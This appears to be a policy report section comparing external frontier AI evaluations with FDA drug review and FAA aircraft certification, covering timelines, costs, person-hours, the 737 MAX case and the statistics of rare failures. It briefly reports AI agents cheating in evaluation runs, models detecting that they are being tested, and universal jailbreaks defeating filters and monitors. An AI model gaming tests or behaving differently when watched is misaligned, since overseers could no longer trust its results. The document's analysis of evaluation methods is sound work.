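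AI agents can also do some of the evaluator's engineering, at least on small jobs. METR tested this on a public project to speed up the training of a small language model, where each 1% gain had taken human contributors roughly $2,500 worth of work. It calculated the largest budget at which an agent gets better results than a person for the same money. The Decoder reports that this ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, but the apparent gains of two older models were noise. Several runs also contained cheating, so someone had to check the results carefully. METR didn't test the newest models, which may do better.

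Designing tests and judging open-ended work still take skilled people. METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful in November 2026, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evaluators most need scarce experts for these tasks, so automating the rest of a review doesn't remove the main limit on capacity.

Longer tasks can also quickly cancel the savings from automation. If automation halved the work of the six-person team in the 20-day budget, it would save $96,000. Doubling the length of the long tasks from 27 to 54 hours would add about $455,000, nearly five times as much. Models' time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. An evaluator could limit spending by keeping to shorter tasks, but would learn less from each new model as more of those tasks became easy.

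## Comparison with drug approval

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. The whole process often takes more than ten years, but the company spends most of that time on its own research and trials, and the FDA's review of the results takes months. Supporters of stricter AI reviews sometimes compare the whole process, rather than the FDA's review alone, with the days that external evaluators get.

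### From the laboratory to patients

A drug maker begins with laboratory and animal tests, which often take several years. Before giving the drug to people, it sends the FDA the animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trials. The FDA has 30 days to check that volunteers won't face an unreasonable risk. The agency can put a trial on hold but rarely does. The human trials then have three phases, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research.

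| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find safe doses and immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Learn more about side effects and refine the methods for Phase 3 | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Find out whether the drug helps patients, and look for rarer side effects | 25–30% |

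If "several months" means about six, the three phases take 2 to 6.5 years, not counting any gaps between them. Multiplying the shares in the last column suggests that 6% to 7% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3.

FDA's guide tells makers to have two large controlled trials before they apply. In 2025, the agency's leaders decided to ask for only one. Richard Pazdur, who ran FDA's drug centre, resigned that December because of the decision, according to Precision Medicine Online's *Former FDA Officials Express Concerns Around Remaining Expertise, Political Influence at Agency*. The change may not last, since FDA has backtracked on some policies that its former commissioner announced in journal articles, as RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* reports. (RAPS is a society for people who work in regulation.)

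Even a Phase 3 trial can miss rare harms, for the same statistical reason that a few thousand test runs can miss rare misbehaviour in an AI model. If 1,500 of a trial's 3,000 participants receive the drug and none of them has a particular side effect, the true rate of that side effect could still be as high as 1 in 500. Drug makers therefore have to keep monitoring side effects after the drug goes on sale, and some run Phase 4 studies with several thousand more patients.

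### What a new drug costs

Estimates of the cost of developing a drug range from $173 million to $2.6 billion, partly because they include different costs. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the average spending on one successful drug at $173 million. Adding the cost of the drugs that fail raises the figure to $516 million. Adding the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, raises it further to $879 million.

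*Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) also includes the cost of failures and of capital. It uses companies' public financial filings for 63 drugs and estimates a median cost of $985 million per drug and a mean of $1.3 billion. The filings are most useful for smaller companies, because large companies rarely report what they spend on each drug.

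The highest estimate, $2.6 billion, comes from *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016). It is based on confidential data that outsiders can't check, from ten drug companies and covering 106 drugs. Drug companies have an interest in a high estimate because it helps them defend their prices. About $1.4 billion of the total was cash, and the rest was the cost of capital. Human trials accounted for 69% of the cash spending.

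### The regulator's review

When the trials are over, the maker applies for approval, and FDA takes 60 days to check that the application is complete. For a drug with a new active substance, FDA then aims to decide within ten months, or within six if the drug has priority. FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets these goals for 90% of applications. A standard review therefore takes about a year from submission to decision. A major addition, such as the report of another trial, can extend the deadline by three months. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA has proposed keeping the goals for 2028 to 2032, so they are unlikely to change soon.

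FDA's review schedule gives a drug's maker time to respond. The agency tells the company about early problems within 74 days of receiving the application, updates it around the middle of the review, and usually meets with it again two or three months before the deadline. AI developers, by contrast, have often received an evaluator's preliminary results less than a week before release.

The application fee for a drug that needs clinical data is $4,600,753 in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. FDA expects prescription-drug fees to bring in about $1.5 billion in base revenue that year, and it also spends public money on reviews.

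The FDA team that follows a drug through its trials includes a doctor, a statistician, a chemist, specialists in how the drug affects the body and how the body absorbs it, and a project manager. Such teams have become harder to staff. The FDA's drug centre lost 746 people in the last quarter of fiscal 2025 and gained six, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. In the second half of 2025, the FDA completed 78% of drug approvals on time, compared with 85–90% in the past. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets blamed the drop on short staffing.

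### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025, the FDA announced a pilot programme to cut some reviews to one or two months. A company could win a voucher for a drug that served a national priority, such as meeting an unmet medical need, increasing domestic manufacturing or lowering prices. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the standards for approval stayed the same. The FDA planned to save time by reading parts of the application as they arrived and staying in closer contact with the company.

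The target of one or two months excludes two steps that FDA's *FAQs Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* lists, about 60 days of preparation before the application and a short check that the application is complete. The whole process should therefore take at least three to four months.

*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026. FDA approved several of them at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have. FDA's list shows four approvals before the first drug with a new active substance. One of the four was a higher dose of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug that was already on sale and that FDA's reviewers already knew a lot about. Similarly, METR already knew GPT-5 when it reviewed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in two weeks.

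The best-known new drug in the programme is Foundayo, a weight-loss pill from Eli Lilly. PBS's *FDA grants speedy approval to Eli Lilly's weight loss pill for obesity* reports that FDA reviewed it in 50 days. Lilly had tested the pill on more than 3,000 adults, and the results covered 72 weeks of treatment, according to Scientific American's *The weight-loss drug rivalry heats up*. The treatment period alone was about ten times as long as the review. The approval came about five months after Lilly received its voucher. During that time FDA delayed its decision, according to BioSpace's *FDA delays decision for Lilly's obesity pill orforglipron, other priority voucher awardees*.

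Several experts thought the target was too short. Aaron Kesselheim, a physician at Harvard Medical School, said FDA reviewers usually analyse a company's data from scratch so that the company's presentation doesn't sway them. He doubted that FDA had the resources to do this in one or two months, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA's expedited drug reviews are hailed in some quarters* (2026). Peter Stein, a former head of FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", RAPS's *DIA* reports. In Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*, Pazdur argued that FDA should aim for efficiency instead of speed.

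The programme also had problems unrelated to the length of reviews. FDA gave its staff written procedures only in January 2026, a month after the first approval, according to Mintz's *FDA Flux June 2026 Newsletter* (2026). Critics suspected that the programme favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering prices. In June, the drug centre's acting director wrote in a memo that the process had let political appointees overrule career staff without giving evidence for their decisions, as BioCentury (2026) reports.

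The FDA has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department says it is continuing. According to Reuters, career scientists again control the timelines for the nine drugs still under review.

The vouchers show that the FDA can review some drugs much faster when the trials are finished and officials make the drug a priority. It is still unknown whether the faster reviews missed more problems, because twelve approvals in about a year are too few and too recent for rare side effects to have become apparent.

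### Comparing the same stages

A fair comparison sets the maker's testing against the developer's testing and the regulator's review against the external evaluator's.

| Stage | New drug | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by the company | 2 to 6.5 years of human trials, after laboratory and animal tests | More than six months of safety work on GPT-4 |
| Outside review | 6 or 10 months after a 60-day check, or 50 days for Foundayo | Median of about a week in 2025 and 2026, and 36 days at most |
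| After release | Phase 4 studies and reports of side effects | The developer's monitoring and users' reports |

Drugs get much more time than AI models in both testing and review, but the difference is far smaller than a comparison of years with days suggests. Six and a half years of drug trials is about 340 times as long as a one-week external review of a model, but that ratio compares a developer's own testing with an outsider's review. Comparing reviews with reviews, FDA's ten months are about 43 times as long as a week, its six months about 26 times, and its 50 days for Foundayo about seven times. Human trials of drugs take 4 to 13 times as long as the six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4.

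Ten months is also a deadline, so it doesn't measure how much work a review takes. An FDA reviewer may have several applications open at once, just as an AI evaluator may work on a model for only part of its access window.

FDA reviewers mostly study data the drugmaker has already collected, while AI evaluators usually have to run new tests and often see little of the developer's data. An evaluator with one week therefore has to do some of the work of a trial as well as a review. Spending that week on the developer's complete test records would be closer to what FDA reviewers do.

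The gap in money is smaller than the gap in time. The FDA's application fee is about six and a half times the $708,000 estimated earlier for a 20-day AI review. The fee is 0.2% to 0.5% of the cost of developing a drug, including failures and the cost of capital. The AI review would be 0.05% of an assumed training cost of $1.4 billion. But two FDA application fees would exceed METR's total spending in 2024.

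### Arguments for the analogy

Drugs and AI models can both have harmful effects that their buyers can't see. A patient can't tell from taking a drug whether it damages the liver of one user in a thousand. A company that pays for an AI model can see whether it writes good code, but not whether it would help a stranger make a weapon. In both cases, the maker knows much more than the buyer and earns money only if the product goes on sale.

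The FDA addresses the drug maker's conflict of interest by having its own staff analyse the raw data. AI evaluators often have to trust the developer instead, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and public products, and argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or food supply chains. This part of the analogy supports giving evaluators the developer's data and enough time to read it, but it doesn't show how many months they need.

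Drug makers can't choose a friendlier American regulator, and they owe the FDA's fee whether or not it approves the drug. An AI developer, by contrast, can usually choose its evaluators and decide whether to invite them back.

### Differences between drugs and models

A drug is a fixed substance that FDA approves for a particular use and dose. Even the higher dose of semaglutide needed its own approval. People use a frontier model for anything they can describe in words. Its developer can change its instructions and safeguards after release, and users can connect it to tools that make it more capable. Doctors may also prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, but they know which substance they are prescribing and have trial data on it.

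Drug trials also have clear outcomes, such as how many patients recover compared with a control group. Researchers can't run a trial to see whether a model causes a catastrophe, so they measure something easier and argue that it is relevant. The laboratory trial with novices by Hong and colleagues came close to a drug trial but was too small to detect a doubling of the success rate. That would have taken roughly 700 people, which is well within the normal range for a Phase 3 trial, so drug-sized trials would be useful for some AI risks.

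Unlike drugs, some AI models can detect that they are being tested, and larger trials wouldn't fix that. This makes AI harder to assess than a drug and gives evaluators a reason to ask for more time, but it also means copying the FDA's methods wouldn't be enough.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

An early proposal, the legal scholar Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), called for a federal agency that could keep certain complex and dangerous algorithms off the market until trials had shown that they were safe and effective. Tutt thought ordinary lawsuits would be poorly suited to harms that are hard to foresee or trace to a cause.

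Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop (2023) applied the idea to large AI models in *Safe Before Sale*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. They proposed that developers should have to prove a model is safe, rather than regulators having to prove it is dangerous. Regulators would examine the important evidence themselves, with help from outside evaluators, and developers would pay compulsory fees. Reviews would continue throughout a model's life. An evaluator who ran out of time could leave the model unapproved, whereas in most current reviews the developer can go ahead anyway.

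In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) reject a central assumption of such proposals. They argue that whether a model does harm depends mostly on its context. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they would put most of the defence elsewhere, such as in email filters. This is a good argument against expecting one test to certify a model as safe for every use. It is weaker for dangers that come from the model's own conduct, such as deceiving its developer, and for dangers where later defences are poor, such as biological weapons.

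In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher and entrepreneur Jeremy Howard warns that licensing powerful models would concentrate power in the few companies and governments allowed to use them. The largest developers could easily pay the application fee, but years of trials could shut out small ones. Opponents can also cite the voucher programme, where officials who decide which products to speed up have recently come under suspicion of favouritism.

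Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell take a position in between. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they find that drug approval fits AI poorly in several ways, including that the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and many parties are involved in building and using a model. They don't rule out approval, but think regulators would first need better tests and more experience with other kinds of AI regulation. That order makes sense, because an agency that had to approve models today would have to rely on tests that evaluators often consider inconclusive.

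Brundage and colleagues would leave most of the work to private auditors, so governments wouldn't have to employ all the experts. A public-interest body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Auditors would get access to raw data similar to the FDA's, but their findings wouldn't automatically determine whether a model could go on sale.

### The argument from short product life

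A drug can stay in use for decades, so a year's review is short compared with its useful life. In 2026, OpenAI released a major model about every ten weeks. At the FDA's standard pace, a model submitted on the day it was finished would be about five releases out of date when approved. Even the voucher process, including preparation time, would take longer than the interval between releases. Opponents of drug-style approval can also argue that delay does harm if the new model is safer than the one it replaces, or if people need it to defend against attackers who already have something similar.

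Supporters can reply that developers release models this often partly because nothing stops them. If each release needed approval, developers would probably combine several small improvements into one application. That would slow competition between them, which some supporters would welcome, but companies in countries without such a rule could keep releasing at the old pace.

A regulator could also spend less time on small changes. FDA aims to review changes in how a company makes an approved drug within four or six months, and the simplest resubmitted applications within two. But it allows ten months for a new use of an old drug, the same as for a new drug. An AI regulator would need a similar way to tell small changes from large ones, and version numbers wouldn't be enough, as the nominally minor update to Opus 4.6 showed.

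Delay costs more when a model will be on sale for only a short time, but detecting a rare behaviour takes just as many runs however long the model is sold. Replacing the model may not remove a fault, as Labenz found with his spear-phishing prompt for GPT-4.

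## Comparison with aircraft certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner before passengers can fly on it. According to the FAA, approval typically takes five to nine years for a new type and three to five for a changed version of an approved one. These periods begin when the manufacturer applies, often years before the aircraft exists. The FAA works alongside the manufacturer from then on, whereas the FDA does most of its review after a drug's trials end.

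### From application to certificate

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides aircraft certification into seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the agency on the planned aircraft and applies for a type certificate for the design and a production certificate for how it will build the aircraft. The FAA appoints a project manager, decides how many staff it needs and makes a first assessment of the risks.

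In the second phase, the FAA sets the certification basis, the list of rules this particular aircraft has to meet. Existing rules don't always fit a new design. Boeing built the 787's fuselage and wings from composite materials, but regulators had based their standards on the performance of metal aircraft, according to the US government's audit office, GAO (2011). The FAA can fill such gaps with special conditions, or accept an unusual feature if the manufacturer shows that it is equally safe. An application for a large airliner lapses after five years unless the FAA allows longer, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile, so a manufacturer can't rely on old rules indefinitely.

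The manufacturer then writes certification plans that state, for each rule, whether it will show compliance by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA decides in advance what result it will accept. AI evaluators usually have no say in which results would stop a release.

While the manufacturer prepares for production, the FAA audits its factory. In the test phase, FAA inspectors check that the prototypes match the approved design, and they authorise and oversee the official flight tests. The manufacturer corrects any faults. The FAA issues the type certificate once the aircraft has met every rule on the list, and the production certificate once the manufacturer has shown that it can build the same aircraft repeatedly.

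Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. AI doesn't need this step because every copy of a model is identical. After the aircraft enters service, the FAA keeps inspecting the factories and can ground the whole fleet.

### The 787, the 737 MAX and the 777X

The 787 dates below come from AviationPros' *FAA Approves Production of Boeing 787 Dreamliner* and Boeing (2011). The dates for the first 737 MAX models come from the FAA, and those for the MAX 7 come from the FAA (2026). Vasile's *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) covers the MAX 10, and Airways and CAPA's *Boeing books 300 commercial aircraft orders in 3Q2026* cover the 777X.

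| Aircraft | Start | First flight | FAA approval | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 787 | Applied 28 March 2003 | 15 December 2009 | 26 August 2011 | 8 years 5 months |
| 737 MAX 8 and 9 | Applied January 2012 | – | March 2017 | About 5 years |
| 737 MAX 7 | – | – | 3 August 2026 | "Almost a decade" |
| 737 MAX 10 | – | – | 20 October 2026 | More than 5 years later than planned |
| 777X | Announced November 2013 | January 2020 | Still in flight tests in October 2026 | About 13 years so far |

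About 80% of the 787's certification period passed before the aircraft first flew. The 20 months (88 weeks) from first flight to certification are a fairer comparison for a review of a finished AI model. The median external AI review in 2025 and 2026 lasted about one week. During those 88 weeks, six test aircraft flew more than 4,645 hours, and FAA crews flew about a quarter of those hours, or roughly 1,160.

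The 777X shows how a regulator can hold up a product that isn't ready. In May 2021, the FAA wrote to Boeing that it would not certify the aircraft before mid to late 2023. According to African Pilot, the FAA cited a lack of "design maturity" and a serious incident in which a test aircraft pitched without a command from the pilots. Certification flight tests began only in July 2024, four and a half years after the first flight (Boeing, *777-9 begins certification flight testing*, 2024). Boeing still expected to deliver the first aircraft in 2027, but Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* reported in November 2026 that certification was heading for another delay. An AI evaluator who receives a faulty checkpoint can ask for more time but can't make the developer wait.

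The FAA also has a process for late changes. GE Aerospace, which makes the 777X's engines, found that one of the seals was less durable than expected and redesigned it. Boeing can finish the current certification work with the old seal while the FAA separately reviews the new one for production aircraft, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*. The test aircraft will therefore differ slightly from those sold, but the FAA will have checked the difference, whereas AI developers are often left to check late changes to their models themselves.

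### Hours of work

FAA experts logged more than 200,000 hours on the 787's type certificate. According to the Department of Transportation, they included certification engineers, inspectors, test pilots, human-factors specialists and several of the FAA's chief scientists. At 1,760 working hours a year (220 days of eight hours), this is about 114 years of work for one person, or an average of 13 or 14 people working full time for eight years and five months.

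The table converts several AI reviews into person-hours. Reviewers seldom publish both their team's size and how long it worked, so the first three rows use the six-person team from the 20-day budget estimated earlier.

| AI review | Working | Person-hours | FAA's hours on the 787 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people for one week | 6 × 5 × 8 | 240 | 833 |
| Six people for 20 business days | 6 × 20 × 8 | 960 | 208 |
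| The same, with experts, security and write-up | 960 + 320 + 80 + 160 | 1,520 | 132 |
| GPT-4's outside experts | 50 × 10 to 50 × 40 | 500 to 2,000 | 100 to 400 |
| Microsoft's red team on GPT-5, if 70 people worked full time for three weeks | 70 × 15 × 8 | 8,400 | 24 |

The third row leaves out the programmers who provide human baselines. Adding their 2,430 hours would lower the multiple from 132 to 51. The estimate of expert time in the last row is probably too high, because Microsoft's experts probably did not all work full time.

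Most of the gap comes from the length of the work. The FAA team on the 787 was, on average, only about twice the size of the six-person AI team, but it worked for more than eight years. Person-hours also leave out the work that computers do. An AI evaluator can run thousands of tests overnight, while every hour of flight testing needs a crew.

A large developer could afford an AI review on the scale of the 787's, but the review would be very hard to staff. At the earlier budget's rate of $200 an hour, 200,000 hours would cost $40 million, or about 3% of an assumed training cost of $1.4 billion. The work would take METR's roughly two dozen technical staff almost five years. The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other safety staff, but they oversee nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers.

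Returning the 737 MAX to service after two fatal crashes took even more work. *Massive effort to re-certify 737 MAX* (Thomas, 2020) reports 391,000 hours of engineering and software work, 1,847 hours in simulators and 3,000 hours of flying. Thomas doesn't separate Boeing's hours from the regulators', so the 391,000 can't be compared directly with the FAA's 200,000 on the 787. But the total suggests how much work it can take to correct a fault that a review has missed.

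### Checking by the manufacturer's own employees

The FAA's hours cover only part of the checking. Federal law lets the agency delegate some of its work to qualified people and organisations, and the agency has done so since the 1920s. A manufacturer with this authority has a unit of employees who perform certain tasks for the FAA, such as inspecting a finished aircraft and issuing its airworthiness certificate. Congress has repeatedly told the agency to delegate more. The FAA says this is not self-certification, because it oversees the units and stays directly involved in testing novel features.

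AI developers also do most of the testing of their own models, but they mostly choose their own tests and decide what score would be worrying. Boeing's delegated employees check the aircraft against rules that the FAA has set, using methods it has accepted. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of validating the ones a company has picked.

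The FAA can also withdraw this authority. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It restored the authority in 2025, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets*. No AI evaluator has comparable power over a developer's internal tests.

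Delegated employees still depend on the manufacturer for their pay and careers. In September 2022, the FAA issued a policy that requires manufacturers to investigate every allegation of interference with these employees' work and report the results to the agency. The weakness is that the company investigates itself first, although the employees can speak to FAA officials at any time.

A similar arrangement could help an AI evaluator with only a week of access. The evaluator could approve the test plan beforehand, have the developer's staff run most of the tests, and spend the week repeating a sample of them and reading transcripts. That would multiply the hours of testing without extending the access window. It would work only if the evaluator could choose the sample freely and the developer's staff could report problems without risking their jobs.

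### How a five-year review missed the 737 MAX's fault

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX models in March 2017, after about five years. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The review was long, and the FAA had direct access to the aircraft. Its test pilots had even flown with MCAS. But a separate FAA group decides how much training pilots need, and that group lacked an important fact. Boeing had expanded MCAS during development so that it could also act at low speeds. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about this. The group left MCAS out of its report, and American airlines' manuals and training materials left it out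 too. (A jury later acquitted the only one of the two pilots whom prosecutors charged.)

Besides missing information, investigators criticised lax government oversight and problems in the certification process (Laris, Aratani and Duncan, 2020). The FAA's descriptions of the MAX show how uncertain the size of a change can be. *Airworthiness Certification* describes the aircraft as having "minor changes" from the previous 737, while a nearly identical FAA page, last updated in July 2025, calls them "major changes". Both pages give this as the reason for amending the old 737's certificate instead of issuing a new one.

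Boeing had a commercial reason to make the changes look small, since airlines save money when their pilots need little new training. An AI developer would have a similar reason to make its changes look small if minor updates got a shorter review.

The MAX case is therefore a reason not to measure a review by its length. The FAA had five years, legal authority over Boeing and far deeper access to the aircraft than METR had to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but one of its groups still based a decision on a mistaken understanding of the aircraft. Another month of the same access would not have let METR verify OpenAI's answers about how it had trained the model.

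### What changed after the crashes

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history according to *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020). The FAA commissioned a board of experts from NASA, the US Air Force, a federal transport research centre and the FAA itself to review Boeing's fixes. None of them had taken part in the original certification. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022), the board first looked only at the proposed changes to MCAS and later at every modification. The FAA acted on all the board's recommendations for the return to service before lifting the grounding in November 2020. A second team that took no part in the original work can question assumptions that the first team has stopped noticing. Giving the first team more time might not achieve this.

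Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. Under the act, the FAA assembled 24 experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. They worked from February 2023 to February 2024 and made 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA.

The FAA also did more of the critical work on later versions itself. For the MAX 7, it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. It required updates to the flight-control software and the alerting system. It also required a redesigned anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. The MAX 10 was due to enter service in 2020 or 2021, and Vasile attributes its delay to the crashes, the overhaul of certification and the anti-ice problem.

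### When a changed design gets a narrower review

A manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft doesn't have to prove everything again. Under US regulations, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects whether the aircraft is fit to fly. Every other change is major and, according to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*, needs separate approval. Parts that the change doesn't affect can still meet older rules. If the change is significant, the parts it affects generally have to meet the latest rules. One test of significance is whether the assumptions behind the original certification still hold.

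This narrower review can still be long. An amended certificate typically takes the FAA three to five years, but the MAX 7's took almost a decade.

For AI, the approach fits best when the developer changes something around the model but not the model itself. If a developer adds a filter, an evaluator can test the filter and reuse earlier results on what the model knows. If the developer connects the same model to new tools, earlier results on what it knows may still hold, but results on what it can do with that knowledge may not.

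Retraining a model is harder to treat this way. An engineer can point to a part of the aircraft that hasn't changed and explain why a new engine doesn't affect it. Further training can alter numbers throughout a model, and nobody can locate its knowledge of viruses and show that it hasn't changed. An evaluator has to infer from tests whether the new version behaves like the old one. The released version of GPT-4 completed more of ARC's autonomy tasks than the early version, although OpenAI hadn't trained it for them.

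Small changes can also add up. The 737 MAX is the result of decades of changes to a plane from the 1960s. If an AI evaluator compared each model only with the one before, ten small steps could produce a very different model without a full review. The evaluator should compare each new version with the last one that had a full review, and check whether the assumptions of that review still hold. METR did roughly this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using limits from its longer review of GPT-5.

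A developer shouldn't be the only one to decide that a change is small. An evaluator can't judge the size of a change from the version number, and a few quick tests may not be enough. An evaluator could start with a standard set of tests and do a full review if the scores rose by more than an agreed amount, if the tests had become too easy to measure a rise, or if the developer had substantially changed its training methods. The last condition relies on the developer's honesty, so the evaluator would need some way to check training records.

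### Failure rates

Under FAA guidance, a failure that would make a crash almost certain should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could show this by flight testing. If the 787's test aircraft had no such failure in 4,645 hours, the 3/*n* rule puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about one in 1,550 hours. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 57,000 years with six aircraft flying day and night.

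Engineers calculate very low failure rates from the failure rates of the parts. If an aircraft has two systems for the same job, and each fails independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can test each system separately and combine the results. The calculation goes wrong if the systems share a cause of failure, or if a dangerous function relies on only one part, as MCAS relied on one sensor.

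Nobody can yet use measurements of a frontier model's components to calculate how often it will misbehave, for example by deceiving someone, because its developer doesn't assemble it from parts with known failure rates. Evaluators can only run the whole model and count how often it misbehaves. Copying the 787's eight-year schedule wouldn't solve this problem. Filters and monitors around a model are more like an aircraft's backup systems, because testers can measure how often each one misses something. But an attacker who gets past one filter may get past a similar one in the same way, so multiplying their failure rates could greatly underestimate the chance that both fail.

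Developers also discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. Before building an aircraft, Boeing decides how far and how fast it should fly, so the certification plans can list a test for each requirement. Aircraft can still surprise their makers, as the 777X's pitching incident and its engine seal did, but engineers recognise such surprises because they have specified what should happen. An AI evaluator may have no such specification. A tester who connects a model to a chemical database is finding out what the combination can do, and can't plan a test for an ability nobody expected. AI reviews therefore need some time for open exploration, and aircraft certification offers little help in deciding how much.

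Certification also deals mainly with accidents, in which parts wear out and pilots make mistakes at rates engineers can estimate. Many AI reviews are about misuse, where an attacker searches for an input that works. A filter that stops 99.9% of ordinary dangerous requests may stop none from someone who has found a universal jailbreak, so no single failure rate describes how safe the filter is.
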